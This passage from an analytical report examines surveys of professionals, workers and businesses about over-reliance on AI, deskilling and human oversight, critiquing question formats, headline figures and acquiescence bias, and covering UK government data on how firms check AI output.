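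The full report gives 65% as the highest level of concern about over-reliance among organisations less ready for AI. More than 80% of respondents described their organisations as mostly or fully ready, so the less-ready group had at most about 210 people. The 65% is also not the share among people who had at least one concern, since 51% of the whole sample is only about 57% of those people. The insurance trade magazine article *AI Adoption in EHS Has Moved Beyond Experimentation* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives the correct figure.

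The correction from 65% to 51% reduces over-reliance's lead over privacy from 15 points to one, or about ten people. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points on each figure, so the two concerns are effectively tied. Over-reliance also leads only among concerns about AI. When the sponsors asked about the safety challenges of the next three to five years, respondents ranked AI's effect on job safety below infectious disease and an ageing workforce.

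The correction also changes the comparison with Britain. British business leaders chose over-reliance more often than American safety professionals did, by 60% to 51%, whereas the 65% figure made the Americans look slightly more worried. The gap would probably be wider if both surveys had asked the question in the same way, because the British leaders could choose only one concern and the Americans could tick as many as they liked. If Astutis had allowed several choices, presumably at least 60% of the British leaders would have ticked over-reliance, along with others who ranked it second or third. If the Americans had been limited to their single biggest concern, no more than 51% could have chosen it, and the figure would almost certainly have been lower because many of them must have ticked something else as well.

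This reasoning assumes that both groups were choosing between similar options, but the options differed somewhat. The American list had a separate option that mentioned de-skilling, so someone afraid that inspectors would forget how to inspect could tick that and leave over-reliance blank. Moore interprets the British over-reliance option as including the erosion of expertise, so in Britain the same person may well have chosen it. Some of the difference between the countries could come from which option each sponsor used to cover the loss of skills.

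### Options that join two worries

The American option, "Job displacement or de-skilling", combined two things that can happen separately. The sponsors describe the combined concern as less dominant, at 30%, but that figure doesn't show how many people were worried about de-skilling.

A similar problem affects a survey by the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, which asked 400 chief information officers, chief technology officers and other senior technology leaders around the world about the year ahead. According to Electronic Specifier's *1 in 2 technology leaders concerned about over-reliance on AI*, 50% named "over-reliance on AI and potential inaccuracies" as the top concern about using AI in an organisation, and 45% were concerned about reputational issues. Electronic Specifier's *Tech leaders expect agentic AI adoption to accelerate in 2026* describes the first as one of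 the leading concerns, so its exact rank is unclear. The two shares add up to 95%, which would leave only 5% for all other concerns if each leader could give one answer, so it is more likely that the IEEE allowed several.

Suppose that a share a of the leaders worry about over-reliance and a share b worry about inaccuracy. If people tick the option when either worry applies, then

50% = a + b − (the share with both worries),

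and a could be anything from 0% to 50%. If they tick it only when both worries apply, a must be at least 50% and could be as high as 100%. Since nobody knows how each leader read the option, the result is consistent with any level of concern about over-reliance at all.

For example, 200 of the 400 leaders ticked the option. Perhaps 150 of them were worried about chatbots that invent facts and 50 about staff who stop checking, or the other way round. An organisation would need to know which before acting on the result, because a more accurate system would help only with the invented facts.

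Other surveys combine a cause and its effect in one option, such as over-reliance "reducing human skills". This is a smaller problem, since people who tick the option are presumably worried that one will lead to the other. But the option still leaves out anyone who expects skills to fade without over-reliance.

### Professional development and lost skills

The 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools and software to lawyers and accountants, covered 2,275 professionals in law, risk, compliance, tax, accounting, audit and trade, from more than 50 countries. ABA Journal's *Worries about impact of AI switch from fear of job losses* reports that 24% were worried that over-reliance on AI would harm professional development. Privacy, confidentiality and transparency came next with 15%, then malicious use with 14% and data security with 13%. In earlier years, according to the article,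 the main fears had been widespread job losses and malicious use.

Steven Assie, a manager at Thomson Reuters, described this as some lawyers' "No. 1 concern", so each respondent could probably choose only one answer. If so, 24% is a larger result than it looks. It is less than half of the 51% in the American safety survey, but it is nine points ahead of the next concern, while over-reliance in the safety survey was only one point ahead of privacy.

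Assie also gave figures by age, but only for lawyers. The loss of professional skill development was the top concern of 37% of baby boomers (born between the mid-1940s and the mid-1960s) and 14% of Generation Z, whose oldest members were in their late twenties. Few lawyers in their sixties can have been thinking mainly of their own development, so many were presumably worried about their juniors. Some Generation Z lawyers may also have been worried about the loss of skill development but chosen something else as their top concern.

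Assie explained that AI can now write first drafts that junior lawyers used to write, and some firms are changing their training as a result. Lawyers will apply their judgement to reviewing AI's drafts instead of writing their own. Whether that is enough depends on whether people can learn to review a contract without having written one. Bainbridge raised the same problem about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

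Workers in general also worry about their own skills. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* describes a survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers in 29 sectors. The top concern about using AI at work was becoming too dependent on it, chosen by 42%. Another 35% were concerned about losing critical skills, and 28% about being able to identify errors and bias. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could give several answers. Henley's *AI attitudes*, the page for its yearly reports, gives the same figures. The figure of 43% sometimes given for dependence comes from press coverage, including Compare the Cloud's *UK workers report AI change fatigue for second straight year*.

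It is less clear whether the 42% is a share of all 2,900 workers or only of those who use AI. Henley attributes the concerns to "respondents", which suggests all 2,900. But it also reports that 63% sometimes choose not to use available AI tools, and Compare the Cloud describes those people as 63% of AI users. If Henley also asked only AI users about their concerns, and 70% of the sample used AI, for instance, the 42% would come to about 29% of all the workers. The safest reading is that 42% of the people who answered the question were worried about dependence.

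Henley's list has separate options for dependence and the loss of skills, which most sponsors combine. Another option, about identifying errors and bias, comes closest to describing the ability to tell good advice from bad, which people need in order to rely on AI appropriately. Henley's researchers work at a university business school and have less to sell than most sponsors of these surveys, although business schools sell management courses.

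The survey also found that 36% of workers feared AI would replace their role, rising to 44% among Generation Z. The 36% is not directly comparable with the 42% for dependence and the 35% for lost skills, because Henley did not include job loss among the concerns about using AI. Workers answered a separate question about it, so they did not have to weigh it against the other concerns.

In a much larger survey, of 15,000 employees and 1,500 employers in 29 countries, EY (2025) found that 37% of the employees worried that over-reliance on AI could erode their skills and expertise, which is close to Henley's 35%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because EY's press release does not describe the question's format. The release is about companies missing out on productivity because of their talent strategy, a subject on which EY advises clients.

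### Loss of human oversight

*The real fear behind AI at work isn't job loss* (2025), by the recruitment company Talent, is one of the few surveys to ask about control of the system. It found that 58% of respondents feared the loss of human oversight. That placed it second to ethical or compliance risks (60%) and just ahead of inaccuracy or hallucinations (57%), which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Fewer chose difficulty integrating AI (31%) or job displacement (one in four). The shares add up to about 231%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one concern.

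Gosby (2025), in *New report shows one in four workers fear AI job loss*, describes the sample as over 850 business leaders and technology professionals in Australia and New Zealand, so the gap between first and third place is about 25 respondents. Gosby also reports the job-loss result as a fear of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. If Talent asked about agentic AI throughout, oversight would naturally score highly, because such a system can act before anyone has reviewed the action. The 58% describes opinion in 2025, and Talent has since surveyed over 1,500 workers in the two countries for *How is AI really changing the way we work?*

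Respondents may also interpret "loss of human oversight" in different ways. If a manager approves every AI recommendation without reading it, one worker might leave the option blank because someone still signs off, while another might tick it because nobody checks the recommendations. A technology professional might tick it because a system cannot be switched off, without having any view on the quality of people's decisions.

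### When the same workers see two lists

A survey by Resume Now, which sells a CV-writing tool, is unusual because it gave the same people two lists of concerns. For its *AI and Workplace Humanity Report*, the company surveyed 1,003 employed adults in the United States through the online platform Pollfish in October 2025. Two-thirds of respondents were women, compared with a little under half of American workers.

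One list covered the biggest workforce issues linked to AI in 2026. Respondents most often chose "Overreliance on AI reducing human skills" (57%), followed by job displacement or loss (49%), the dehumanisation of work (42%), surveillance or data misuse (36%), lack of transparency or accountability (35%), bias in hiring or promotions (21%) and other concerns (2%). These figures add up to 242%, so each person could choose several issues. Resume Now nevertheless summarised the result as 57% believing that AI reducing human skills would be "the biggest workforce issue in 2026", when those respondents had chosen it as one of the biggest issues and did not necessarily rank it first.

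The other list was about workers' own biggest worry. Job loss came first with 29%, then data misuse or privacy violations with 23%. Loss of creativity or critical thinking at work was third with 20%, ahead of constant surveillance with 18% and hidden bias with 10%.

The order of job loss and skills therefore reversed. This may not be due only to the change from several answers to one, because Resume Now also changed the subject and the options. The first list was about the workforce and the second about the respondent's own fears, and a person may believe without contradiction that AI will weaken everybody's skills while worrying mostly about her own wages. The options matter too, since a worker may rely too much on AI for routine calculations without losing any creativity. To isolate the effect of the format, a researcher would have to give the same options to two randomly chosen halves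 of a sample and let only one half tick several.

Splitting an option changed the ranking too. Surveillance and data misuse were a single option on the first list but separate options on the second, where they had 18% and 23% respectively. If Resume Now had kept them together, the combined option would presumably have had about 41%, well ahead of job loss, which ranked first on the second list.

When a survey lets people tick several concerns, dividing the ticks for one concern by the ticks for all of them makes the result roughly comparable with surveys in other formats. Over-reliance had 51 of every 211 ticks (24%) in the American safety survey and 57 of every 242 (also 24%) in Resume Now's first list. Loss of human oversight had about 25% of the ticks in Talent's survey. Thomson Reuters, which apparently allowed one answer, found 24%.

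The measure is crude because it gives more weight to people who tick many boxes, and a concern's share tends to fall as a sponsor adds options. Talent may also have offered options that it did not publish, which would make its true share smaller. Even so, adjusting for the number of answers removes most of the apparent difference between 24% in one survey and 57% in another. Astutis's leaders remain a clear exception at 60%.

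### What each option captures

None of the published options uses the words "loss of human judgement", and only the Astutis and American safety surveys have options that mention judgement. The table gives the closest option in each survey and the sense of the concern it is nearest to.

| Survey and sample | Closest option | Format | Share | Rank | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astutis 2026, UK business leaders, number unpublished | "over-reliance on technology versus human judgment" | Single-choice | 60% | 1st | Decisions passing to the system, over-reliance or deskilling |
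| Astutis 2026, UK employees, number unpublished | The same | Single-choice | Nearly half | 1st | The same |
| Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council 2026, 1,053 US safety and operations leaders | "Overreliance on AI instead of human judgment" | Multiple-response | 51% | 1st, one point ahead of privacy | Decisions passing to the system, or over-reliance |
| IEEE, via Electronic Specifier, 400 technology leaders worldwide | "over-reliance on AI and potential inaccuracies" | Probably multiple-response | 50% | 1st or near it | Over-reliance, mixed with inaccuracy |
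| Thomson Reuters 2025, via ABA Journal, 2,275 professionals in over 50 countries | Over-reliance harming professional development | Apparently single-choice | 24% | 1st | Failure to form judgement, or deskilling |
| Resume Now 2025, 1,003 US workers, workforce issues | "Overreliance on AI reducing human skills" | Multiple-response | 57% | 1st | Deskilling |
| Resume Now 2025, same workers, own biggest worry | "Loss of creativity or critical thinking at work" | Single-choice | 20% | 3rd | Deskilling |
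| Henley Business School 2026, 2,900 UK workers | Becoming overly dependent on AI | Multiple-response | 42% | 1st | Over-reliance, as a habit |
| Henley Business School 2026, same workers | Losing critical skills | Multiple-response | 35% | 2nd | Deskilling |
| EY 2025, 15,000 employees in 29 countries | Over-reliance eroding skills and expertise | Not stated | 37% | Not stated | Deskilling |
| Talent 2025, over 850 leaders and technology professionals in Australia and New Zealand | Loss of human oversight | Multiple-response | 58% | 2nd | Decisions passing to the system, or nobody answering for them |

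Most of these options are about over-reliance or lost skills. Only Thomson Reuters asked about professional development, and a respondent who chose that option might have been worried about experienced colleagues no longer learning, rather than about trainees. Respondents to the American safety survey considered knowing how to use AI more important for junior staff than field experience. The survey's sponsors took this to mean that juniors can learn basic safety skills on the job, but they can do that only if the job still gives them practice. In the same survey, 44% planned to use automation or AI to help make up for the loss of retiring staff, who are often the people juniors learn from.

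The fear that nobody will take responsibility for a decision hardly appears among the options. The closest was Resume Now's "Lack of transparency or accountability", chosen by 35%, but it combines not knowing how a system reached its decision with not knowing who is responsible for it. The American safety survey asked only about transparency, so a director whose main worry was that nobody would accept responsibility after an injury would have had no obvious option to choose.

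## Surveys that ask how far people agree or what they expect

Some sponsors ask how strongly respondents agree with a single statement instead of offering a list. Others ask for a forecast, such as how long a trainee will need to become a trusted adviser. Either method can measure a concern without making respondents choose between it and others, such as privacy or cost. But the headline figure depends on which answers the sponsor counts as agreement and how readily people agree with the wording.

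### Auditors and the middle answer

The research company IDC surveyed auditors and accountants in December 2025 for Caseware, which sells software to them. It asked whether AI tools risk undermining professional judgement, which an auditor uses, for example, to decide whether a company's estimate of its bad debts is believable. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88% agreed "to at least some degree". IT Brief New Zealand's *US audit firms shift focus from AI adoption to oversight* (2026) gives the figure as 36%.

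Both can be right. The global figure of 36% almost certainly covers only people who agreed or strongly agreed. Caseware's *Dutch firms turn to AI to improve audit quality* (2026) reports that 27% of Dutch respondents did so, and Caseware's *German audit and accounting firms advance AI adoption* (2026) reports 41% for Germans. The American figure was also 36%, and Americans made up about 40% of the sample, with Germans and Dutch at 10% each. For the global figure to be 36%, respondents in Britain, Canada and Australia would need to average about 37%, which is plausible.

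The 88% must then include people who gave a weaker answer. If both figures come from one question, simple subtraction gives three groups.

| Group | Share | People, out of 1,005 | In the 36%? | In the 88%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 36% | About 360 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave an answer in the middle | 52% | About 520 | No | Yes |
| Rejected the statement | 12% | About 120 | No | No |

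More than half the sample is in the middle group, and Caseware's press releases do not give the wording of the middle answers. If these people ticked something like "slightly agree", then 88% did see some risk. If they ticked "neither agree nor disagree", the 88% is only the share who did not disagree. Accounting Today's phrase "to at least some degree" supports the first reading. Caseware's *AI is reshaping audit and accounting* also supports it. It reports that 79% in the same survey rated the risk of biased algorithms as significant, and that total includes people who chose "moderately". This suggests that Caseware tends to count middle answers as concern, but it doesn't settle what the middle answers were here.

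The 36% figure suggests that over a third of senior auditors clearly see a risk to judgement, while the 88% figure suggests, at best, that few of them rule it out. Accounting Today goes further and describes the vast majority as having "expressed concern", but a person who slightly agrees that a risk exists need not be worried about it. The statement is also mild enough that an audit partner who puts the chance of harm at one in a hundred could agree that AI "could risk" undermining judgement. It does not specify whose judgement is at risk either, so one respondent may have been thinking of partners who approve AI output too readily and another of trainees who never learn to question a client.

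Mixing the two ways of counting also distorts comparisons. If only people who agreed or strongly agreed are counted, more said AI can improve audit quality (53%) than were worried (36%). Accounting Today sets the 53% beside the 88%, which uses the broader count, and this makes worry look much more common than optimism.

Caseware's *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI* (2026) describes the 1,005 respondents as directors, vice-presidents, top executives and partners in firms with at least 11 employees. The results therefore leave out juniors and people who practise alone. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 36% would be about three percentage points. For the Germans and the Dutch, with about 100 respondents each, it would be nine or ten points, so chance could easily produce a gap almost as large as the 14 points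 between them.

Caseware also asked for the single biggest barrier to adopting AI. Cost came first with 34%, then a lack of technical talent with 30%, so no barrier related to judgement can have had more than 30%. This is consistent with the 36%, because a firm can believe that AI threatens judgement and still be held back mainly by the price. But it suggests that the concern has limited influence on whether firms buy AI. The concern may have more influence on how they use it, since 64% of respondents, and 73% in the United States, said that auditors should always validate AI output they rely on for professional conclusions. These answers describe a standard, and auditors who endorse it may still skip the check when they are busy.

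A study without a software sponsor found a more widespread worry, but it was about errors. ICAS (2026), the professional body for Scotland's chartered accountants, commissioned two business schools to study generative AI at one mid-sized British firm. Of more than 200 staff who answered surveys, 72% worried that the technology could produce errors or wrong decisions, 52% raised client privacy and 21% were concerned about their job security. ICAS's headline for the study was that AI can't replace human judgement, but none of these figures measures a fear of losing that judgement. Accountants who expect errors have a reason to keep checking the technology's output, so the 72% may include many people who regularly use their judgement.

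### How soon a junior can be trusted

Thomson Reuters asked about the development of judgement more directly in 2026 than it had the year before. In March and April, it surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries for its *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, covering law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade. Of these, 48% were concerned about AI's effect on the development of independent judgement, 45% about its effect on learning through experience and 28% about the quality of mentoring.

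The report does not include the questions, but the three shares add up to 121%, so respondents could express more than one concern. The 48% therefore can't be compared with the 24% in the company's 2025 survey, which apparently allowed only one answer.

Thomson Reuters also reports that 71% thought people starting their careers need organised help from experienced colleagues to build "the skills AI risks displacing". If respondents saw that wording, anyone who supported mentoring also had to accept that AI puts skills at risk. Few senior professionals would oppose mentoring in any case, so the 71% is weak evidence of worry.

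Legal professionals expected the time it takes to reach trusted judgement to lengthen by an average of 1.7 years, while tax professionals expected it to shorten by an average of 1.0 years. Runyon (2026), in *2026 Future of Professionals*, explains that the legal figure is about early-career lawyers, so many respondents were predicting other people's progress. Since the two averages have opposite signs, respondents must have been able to answer in either direction. This makes the forecasts more informative than a question about concerns, which gives people who think AI speeds up learning no way to record that view.

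The average of 1.7 years does not show how many lawyers expect a delay. The answers would average about 1.7 years if nearly every lawyer expected a delay of one or two years, but also if a third expected five years and the rest expected no change. Thomson Reuters also does not give the original length of the path. An extra 1.7 years lengthens a four-year path by over 40%, but a ten-year path by only 17%.

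The professions may differ because their juniors do different work. When AI writes first drafts, junior lawyers lose the practice they used to learn from. Tax juniors spend much of their time collecting figures and completing returns, and may reach harder questions sooner if software does this for them. Thomson Reuters similarly says that juniors at firms that use AI for groundwork can do substantive work from the first day and develop judgement faster, but that these firms must plan more deliberately for juniors to get basic experience.

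Hope may also play a part. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders* notes that these firms have long been short of talent. A partner who can't recruit enough experienced staff has a strong motive to believe that trainees will be ready a year early. "Trusted judgement" may also mean different things in the two fields. A tax partner might picture a junior whose returns need few corrections, while a lawyer might picture someone who can advise a client to settle a case.

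The tax forecast could do harm if it is wrong. Thomson Reuters reports on its tax and accounting page that 49% of professionals in firms expect entry-level roles to decrease within two to three years. In its guidance for firm leaders, it warns that if firms hire fewer juniors because they assume AI helps people develop judgement sooner, someone still has to provide the training that makes this true. Experiments on how people learn with AI test these forecasts more directly than surveys of expectations can.

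Some senior auditors already limit what juniors do with AI. In the Caseware survey, according to Accounting Today, respondents generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for routine administration, gathering and summarising information, and reviewing data. They trusted second- or third-year staff to use it for first drafts as well. This limit would leave beginners some drafting to do by hand, whether or not firms intended it as training.

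Thomson Reuters also asked who is responsible when AI-assisted work contains an error, a question few other sponsors have asked. The report calls the answer "unambiguous" because 47% placed final responsibility on the individual professional, but 53% did not give this answer. In a profession where someone has to sign the advice, this much disagreement is a reason to take seriously the fear that nobody will answer for a decision.

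Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) points out that the survey's findings on what professionals want from AI closely match how Thomson Reuters markets its own legal assistant. The forecasts are less open to suspicion of serving its marketing, because a delay of 1.7 years for young lawyers is an awkward result for a company that sells AI to law firms, although it can also present its products as the safer choice.

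Business leaders outside the professions have a similar worry about juniors. For *Human by Design* (2026), BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification and training, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. It asked whether junior employees were failing to develop the right skills because they consulted AI instead of a manager. It also asked whether the leaders themselves now turned to AI by default for answers they would once have sought from a colleague, whether they used AI tools without official approval, and whether AI was helping to reduce headcount. Between 42% and 57% said yes to each of the four questions, so the worry about juniors is common among leaders but far from universal.

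A leader who agrees with the statement about juniors is agreeing that juniors go to AI before their manager, that their skills are suffering, and that the first causes the second. A leader who has noticed weak skills but blames remote working would have to disagree, or agree with an explanation she doubts. Combining these claims in one statement could raise or lower the figure.

The leaders were also describing other people, and BSI acknowledges that it did not collect the views of employees, who "may tell a different story". Almost three-quarters of the same leaders were confident in the training their staff receive on using AI output, so some of them must have been confident in the training and still worried about juniors. The two views are compatible, since a course on checking AI output doesn't replace a manager who explains why last year's decision went wrong.

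### Workers describing their own dependence

GoTo, which sells communications and IT support software, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,500 employees and IT leaders for *The Pulse of Work in 2026*. Fair Play Talks, a workplace news site, reports that nearly half of employees believed they rely too heavily on AI, and that 39% thought overdependence was weakening their skills and making them "less intelligent", rising to 46% among Generation Z.

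The 39% figure doesn't distinguish losing a skill from becoming less intelligent, which is a harsher thing to say about oneself. An employee who can no longer write a report without help has lost an ability through lack of practice, but she may reason as well as ever about everything else. The figure is also based on self-assessment. People may notice that a task feels harder without AI long before their work gets worse, or they may fail to notice that their work has got worse.

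Two other results from the same survey come closer to over-reliance in its strict sense. 28% of employees trusted AI more than their own judgement, and 29% believed AI already does their job better than they can. If these are largely the same people, and they are right about the AI, their trust is justified and they are not over-relying. A clearer sign of trouble is that 43% of workers said they had knowingly submitted AI-generated content that they suspected contained errors. These workers still had the judgement to notice a possible fault, but they submitted the work anyway. Fair Play Talks also reports that 60% of employees felt pressure to use AI to be more productive, which may explain some of these submissions better than blind trust does.

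Nearly half of employees said they rely too much on AI, and 80% said they do not use it to its full potential, so at least a quarter must have said both. Both can be true, since a person can overuse AI for emails and neglect it for spreadsheets. But both statements sound reasonable, and some people may have agreed with each without considering the other.

The marketing group Acceleration Community of Companies (ACC) avoided this problem by making workers choose between two worries. In its May 2026 survey of 1,000 full-time American employees, 74% were more worried about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss* puts the figure at 78% for Generation Z, 72% for millennials and 74% for Generation X. These differences could be due to chance if each group had a few hundred members.

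HRD's headline is wrong about what workers compared, and so is the headline of Tarre (2026), *US workers fear AI dependence more than job losses*. Tarre also writes that fear of dependence was more common than fear of job loss. But the question both articles describe compared dependence with falling behind, and neither article gives a figure for job loss. A worker who was very afraid of losing her job to AI could have given either answer. In Resume Now's survey, which used the same online panel, Pollfish, American workers chose job loss as their own biggest worry more often than any loss of thinking skills.

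The 74% may also partly reflect how little respondents worried about falling behind. HRD and Tarre report that workers who use AI estimated it saves them an average of 15 hours a week, and people who use it that much have little reason to fear adopting it too slowly. As with Astutis's question about the single biggest concern, the 74% doesn't show how strong the worry is. ACC's separate finding that 66% worry about AI diminishing their creativity is better evidence that many workers are concerned at all, but that figure depends on how readily people accept a worry suggested to them.

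### Why people agree with statements

Some survey respondents agree with almost any statement, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. They do so out of politeness, to finish quickly, or because they think of reasons the statement might be true and stop before thinking of reasons against it. Vague, plausible statements about AI make this easy, because respondents can agree that software could undermine judgement without knowing much about auditing.

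A simple model shows how much difference it can make. Suppose that a share a of respondents agree with whatever they read, and that the others answer according to their opinion. Among these others, a share t believe that AI weakens professional judgement. The share who agree with the statement "AI weakens professional judgement" is then

a + (1 − a) × t.

If 15% of respondents agree without considering the question (a) and 40% of the rest are worried (t), then 49% of respondents would agree (15% + 85% × 40%). A writer could report that half the profession is worried, although only 40% of those who considered the question are.

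Now suppose that the sponsor uses the opposite statement, "AI does not weaken professional judgement". The 15% agree again, along with 60% of the others, which makes 66%, so the same profession now looks confident. The two results add up to 115%, and the excess over 100% is a, the share who agree with anything. A sponsor could therefore measure acquiescence by giving each statement to a randomly chosen half of the sample. The calculation assumes that everyone has an opinion and that the statements are true opposites. With a neutral option, the sum would understate acquiescence.

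The published figures from the Caseware survey don't include such a pair, but they suggest that nationalities differ in how readily they agree. Only 30% of Dutch respondents agreed that AI can improve audit quality, against 49% of Germans and 63% of Americans. The Dutch were also the least likely of the three to agree that it could undermine judgement. They may have less faith in AI and less fear of it, or they may just tick "agree" less often. If they just tick "agree" less often, the gap between 27% in the Netherlands and 41% in Germany is poor evidence of which country's auditors are more worried. Comparing the two statements within each country is safer. More respondents agreed that AI can improve quality than that it could undermine judgement, by three percentage points in the Netherlands, eight in Germany and 27 in the United States.

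A balanced question reduces acquiescence by describing both sides, which leaves no single statement to agree with. IDC could have asked: "Some auditors think that using AI will weaken their professional judgement. Others think it will strengthen it, or make no difference. Which is closest to your view?" Half the respondents would see the options in reverse order, because people in a hurry may pick the first one they read. A "no opinion" option would keep undecided respondents from being counted on either side. BSI would need to split its statement into several questions. The first would ask whether juniors' skills have improved, declined or stayed the same, and a later one would ask the leaders who saw a change what they think caused it.

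Both sides of ACC's question were worries, so it could not record the view that AI does no harm. Thomson Reuters' forecast question was closer to balanced, because respondents could predict either a delay or a gain. It also produced the only result here in which two professions favoured opposite answers.

A sponsor could test the effect of the wording at very little cost. IDC could have given a random half of its 1,005 respondents its original statement and the rest a balanced version. Any difference of more than about six percentage points between the two groups would then probably have been due to the wording.

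## Official surveys of representative samples of businesses

Governments also survey businesses about AI, mainly to learn how many use it and what stops the others. Usually one employee answers for the whole business, so a result of 60% means 60% of businesses, however many people they employ. The researchers also try to make their sample representative of all businesses, which companies that poll their own customers rarely attempt.

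The most detailed British source is *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's contractors interviewed 3,500 private businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. The government repeated the research between January and April 2026, with 3,503 telephone interviews and 50 longer follow-up interviews. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results that October in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

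### How the sample represents firms

In 2025 the interviewers called businesses with at least five employees from a commercial database, with an interview target for each size and sector. They spoke to far more large firms than a random sample would have included, and to more firms in sectors likely to use AI. DSIT corrected for this by counting each interview with a firm of five to nine employees as about 1.28 interviews, and each one with a firm of 250 or more as about 0.2. This weighting lowered the share of firms that used AI from 20% (700 of the 3,500 interviews) to 16%.

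After weighting, firms with fewer than 50 employees made up 91% of the sample and large firms less than 2%. The results therefore mostly describe small firms, although a single large firm may employ thousands of people whose judgement could be affected.

Only 9% of the 38,983 businesses called completed the survey. Most of the rest could not be reached or gave no definite answer, and 7% refused. A low response rate distorts results most when people's views on the subject affect whether they take part. In a test round, people whose firms did not use AI felt that the survey was irrelevant to them, so DSIT reduced this risk by rewriting the introduction to focus on new technology in general. Because the interviewers worked to targets, the sample was not strictly random, and any margin of error is approximate.

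DSIT also left out public administration, education and health, apart from a few firms that turned out to belong to those sectors. Its figures therefore provide almost no evidence about doctors, teachers or welfare officials.

### How much firms check

In 2025 DSIT asked firms that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. Of these firms, 67% said "significant input or checking" and 17% said "some", which together make up the 84% that DSIT reports as applying at least some input or checking. Another 10% said "a little" and 2% said none. The rest said that it varied or that they didn't know.

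The 2026 figure was 81%, according to *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026), a blog post that also promotes Saxton's own framework of AI controls. Saxton treats this as a fall in checking, but the difference may be due to chance. AI use had doubled to 32% of businesses, so about 1,100 of the firms interviewed in 2026 probably used it. With random samples of 700 and 1,100, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3.6 percentage points, and weighting makes the margin wider.

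Even if the fall is real, it could have happened without any firm becoming less careful, because about half of the firms using AI in 2026 were new to it. If the figure were still 84% among earlier users and 78% among new ones, the average would be 81%.

The share of all businesses that used AI and did not report at least some checking rose from 2.6% in 2025 (16% of the 16% using AI) to 6.1% in 2026 (19% of the 32% using AI). Growth in AI use contributed more to this rise than any change in checking. If the share of AI-using businesses that reported checking had stayed at 84%, the figure would still have risen to 5.1%.

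Medium-sized firms, with 50 to 249 employees, were less likely than large firms to report checking in both years. Saxton reports that 8% of those using AI in 2026 did no checking, compared with under 1% of large firms. In 2025, 77% of medium-sized firms reported at least some checking, compared with 87% of both the largest and the smallest. Saxton guesses that at this size several teams are using AI before anyone has the authority to oversee it. This fits the figures better than the possibility that medium-sized firms check less because they automate more than small ones and nobody can read every output of an automated process. Large firms automate even more but report more checking.

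The phrase "input or checking" covers two activities, so an employee who writes a careful prompt has provided input even if she sends the result without reading it. DSIT's report does not show how respondents understood the question, because the wording printed under the results is from a different question, about how many staff use AI.

DSIT's contractors also held 100 longer interviews in 2025, which give a better idea of what checking involves. Most firms said that someone always reviewed the output, but one large firm that used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks said "There is no oversight required." The reviewer was usually the person who had used the AI, and only a few firms had a set procedure, such as a checklist. One very small firm used ChatGPT to write blog posts and relied on the employee who requested each post to correct it from their own knowledge of the subject. That works only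 as long as the employee has this knowledge, which deskilling would remove.

A light check may be enough for much of the work businesses do with AI. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that administration and marketing were the most common uses in 2026, and that only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. The typical check in these surveys is probably more like proofreading an email than deciding whether a production line is safe.

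Respondents also have a reason to give a reassuring answer, since someone in charge of a firm's technology is unlikely to tell a government interviewer that nobody checks its output. An organisation can also truthfully report that staff check every case even when, as with Robodebt, they have too little time to do it properly. Measuring how many errors such checks catch requires experiments and workplace records.

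According to Saxton, the firms interviewed in 2026 placed responsibility on the human user, "not the AI itself", but most had no written policy on AI. An employee in such a firm may be held responsible for an AI system's mistake without any rule about what she should have checked, which is close to the position of Elish's operators. Some firms wanted an external standard or an accreditation mark, which suggests they were unsure what good oversight would require.

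### Barriers that leave out judgement

In 2025 DSIT also asked all 3,500 businesses what prevented them from adopting AI, or had done so in the past. The list contained nine specific barriers. Respondents could name several, and they rated how significant each one was. Multiplying the share of businesses that named a barrier by the share of those that rated it significant gives a rough estimate of how many businesses faced a significant barrier of that kind.

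| Barrier in the 2025 survey | Businesses naming it | Of those, share rating it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited AI skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms for developing AI models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex or hard to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
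| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost too high | 23% | 76% | 17% |
| Data too complex | 21% | 70% | 15% |
| Tied to one vendor | 7% | 60% | 4% |

None of the nine mentions judgement, over-reliance or the loss of human skills. "Limited AI skills" means that staff do not know enough about AI, not that AI will make them worse at their own work.

The nearest option is "ethical concerns", which 22% of businesses named as a barrier. DSIT describes it as the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the businesses that named it. Across all businesses, more than twice as many were significantly held back by having found no use for AI as by ethical concerns. When DSIT's interviewers asked what the ethical concerns were, the answers included job losses, the effect on decision-making and bias in hiring. Some of the 22% may therefore have been worried about judgement, but there is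 no way to tell how many. The share of businesses with that worry could also be higher than 22%, since a manager could fear that her staff will stop thinking and not regard that as an ethical matter.

Another result from the same survey shows that a survey can miss a common concern if it doesn't list it as an option. DSIT asked the 700 firms already using AI what stopped them from using it more widely, and offered the same nine barriers. Only 2% gave confidentiality or data protection, which was not among the nine, so those firms had presumably raised it themselves. Yet data security was one of the most common challenges in the longer interviews, and some firms said that it had stopped them from deploying AI. Over-reliance was not on the list either, so the survey could have missed it in the same way.

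The question was also about barriers, and Caseware's results suggested that a firm can worry about judgement and still adopt AI. Most firms in DSIT's longer interviews likewise said that concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI.

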